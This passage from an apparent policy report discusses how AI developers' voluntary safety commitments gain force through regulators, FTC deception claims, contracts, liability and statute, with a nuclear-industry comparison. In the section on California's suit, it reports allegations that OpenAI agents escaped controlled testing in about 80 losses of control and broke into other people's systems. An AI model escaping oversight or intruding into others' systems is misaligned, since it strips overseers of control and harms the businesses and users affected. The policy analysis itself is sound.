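| Who checked | The members themselves | Experienced nuclear staff from outside the plant | Mostly the developers, with some outside reviews |
| Cost of a bad result | Little | Embarrassment before other chief executives, and pressure from insurers | Bad publicity, and fines under some state laws |
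| Regulator that could shut a plant or stop a model | Only for breaches of ordinary law | Yes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None devoted to frontier AI |
| Competition between companies | Strong | Weak, since most operators had regional monopolies | Very strong |

INPO still needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The regulator was also tightening its own rules during this period, so nobody can attribute all of the industry's improvement to INPO.

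Like nuclear operators, frontier developers have some shared interest in safety, because a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all of them. But they compete far more intensely, and a developer that slows down may lose customers immediately. They also keep their methods secret from one another, so it is hard to use a rival's engineers as inspectors. The INPO example is therefore a good reason to use expert inspectors and common standards, but it gives little reason to expect that AI companies would discipline one another without a regulator's backing.

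### How a voluntary promise acquires legal force

A promise can become enforceable even if no law required the company to make it.

#### Claims of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. If a developer publicly promises to test every model before release and then skips a test, the FTC could bring a case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions such cases as a possible way to enforce the White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

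Enforcing these plans through the FTC's power to act against deceptive statements has large gaps. A vague promise is hard to enforce, and a company that promised nothing can't be accused of breaking its word. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks the order. It would also have to prove that the company broke its promise, and a good audit report could supply that proof.

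#### Contracts

A developer can also make its safety commitments in a contract. It can rewrite its own framework alone, but changing a contract normally requires the other side's consent. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's Attorney General that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a *Politico* report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Customers and insurers could demand similar terms. An auditor should ask for any such contracts, because they may contain firmer promises than the framework.

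#### Liability for damage

People harmed by a model may be able to sue the developer for negligence, and they could use its framework as evidence of the risks it knew about. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a decision has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

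According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned in a document for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under two laws much older than the state's frontier AI act. The Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

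The unfair competition claim is based partly on OpenAI's assurances. California alleges that the company told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact its agents had escaped and it had missed the signs. For this claim, a court would compare what OpenAI said with what it did, much as a compliance auditor would.

A developer could lose a nuisance claim like California's even if it had followed its framework perfectly, because the claim concerns the danger it created rather than the promises it made. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Deciding this claim is the closest a judge would come in this case to making an adequacy assessment.

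The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count the violations differently and impose far larger penalties, but an order changing OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

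OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

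The four advocacy groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law but go further, arguing that none of the five companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm. If either case succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to keep their promises and perhaps to make better ones, but they may also decide to say less in public. Both cases came after agents had broken into other people's systems, too late to prevent that harm.

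### Flexible promises or standards set by law

The Cato Institute considers flexibility the main strength of voluntary commitments. Companies can change their controls as models change, and an auditor may find a flaw before anyone is hurt. Because companies choose their own auditors, the government does not need to run a licensing system, which Cato regards as a common source of problems. If something still goes wrong, a record of audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident.

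Cato itself has serious doubts about the accord. A new developer that never signed it might ignore it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may later apply to them. Nobody has specified who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action. Cato worries that this uncertainty gives the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

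These doubts are also a reason to put some standards into law. A statute applies even to companies that signed no voluntary commitments, and a developer can't rewrite it when compliance becomes expensive. It can raise c by listing dangers that every framework must cover, and s by setting a minimum level of protection. It can also limit officials' powers, which Cato should support.

Legislators might still choose the wrong standards. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that a company can revise its framework at any time, while every change to a law requires a new political fight. He suggested that laws could require outside audits and leave the details to companies, which is roughly what Illinois has done. This approach keeps the standards flexible, but it also lets each developer decide how much protection is enough.

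It would be better for the law to set the parts of a plan that a company has the strongest motive to weaken: which dangers the plan must cover, how much risk may remain, who can see the evidence and who can order a halt. Developers would choose the tests and safeguards, and a regulator could update the technical requirements without a new statute. Setting the acceptable level of risk would be very difficult, but developers already do so whenever they release a model, usually without stating a figure, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no say.
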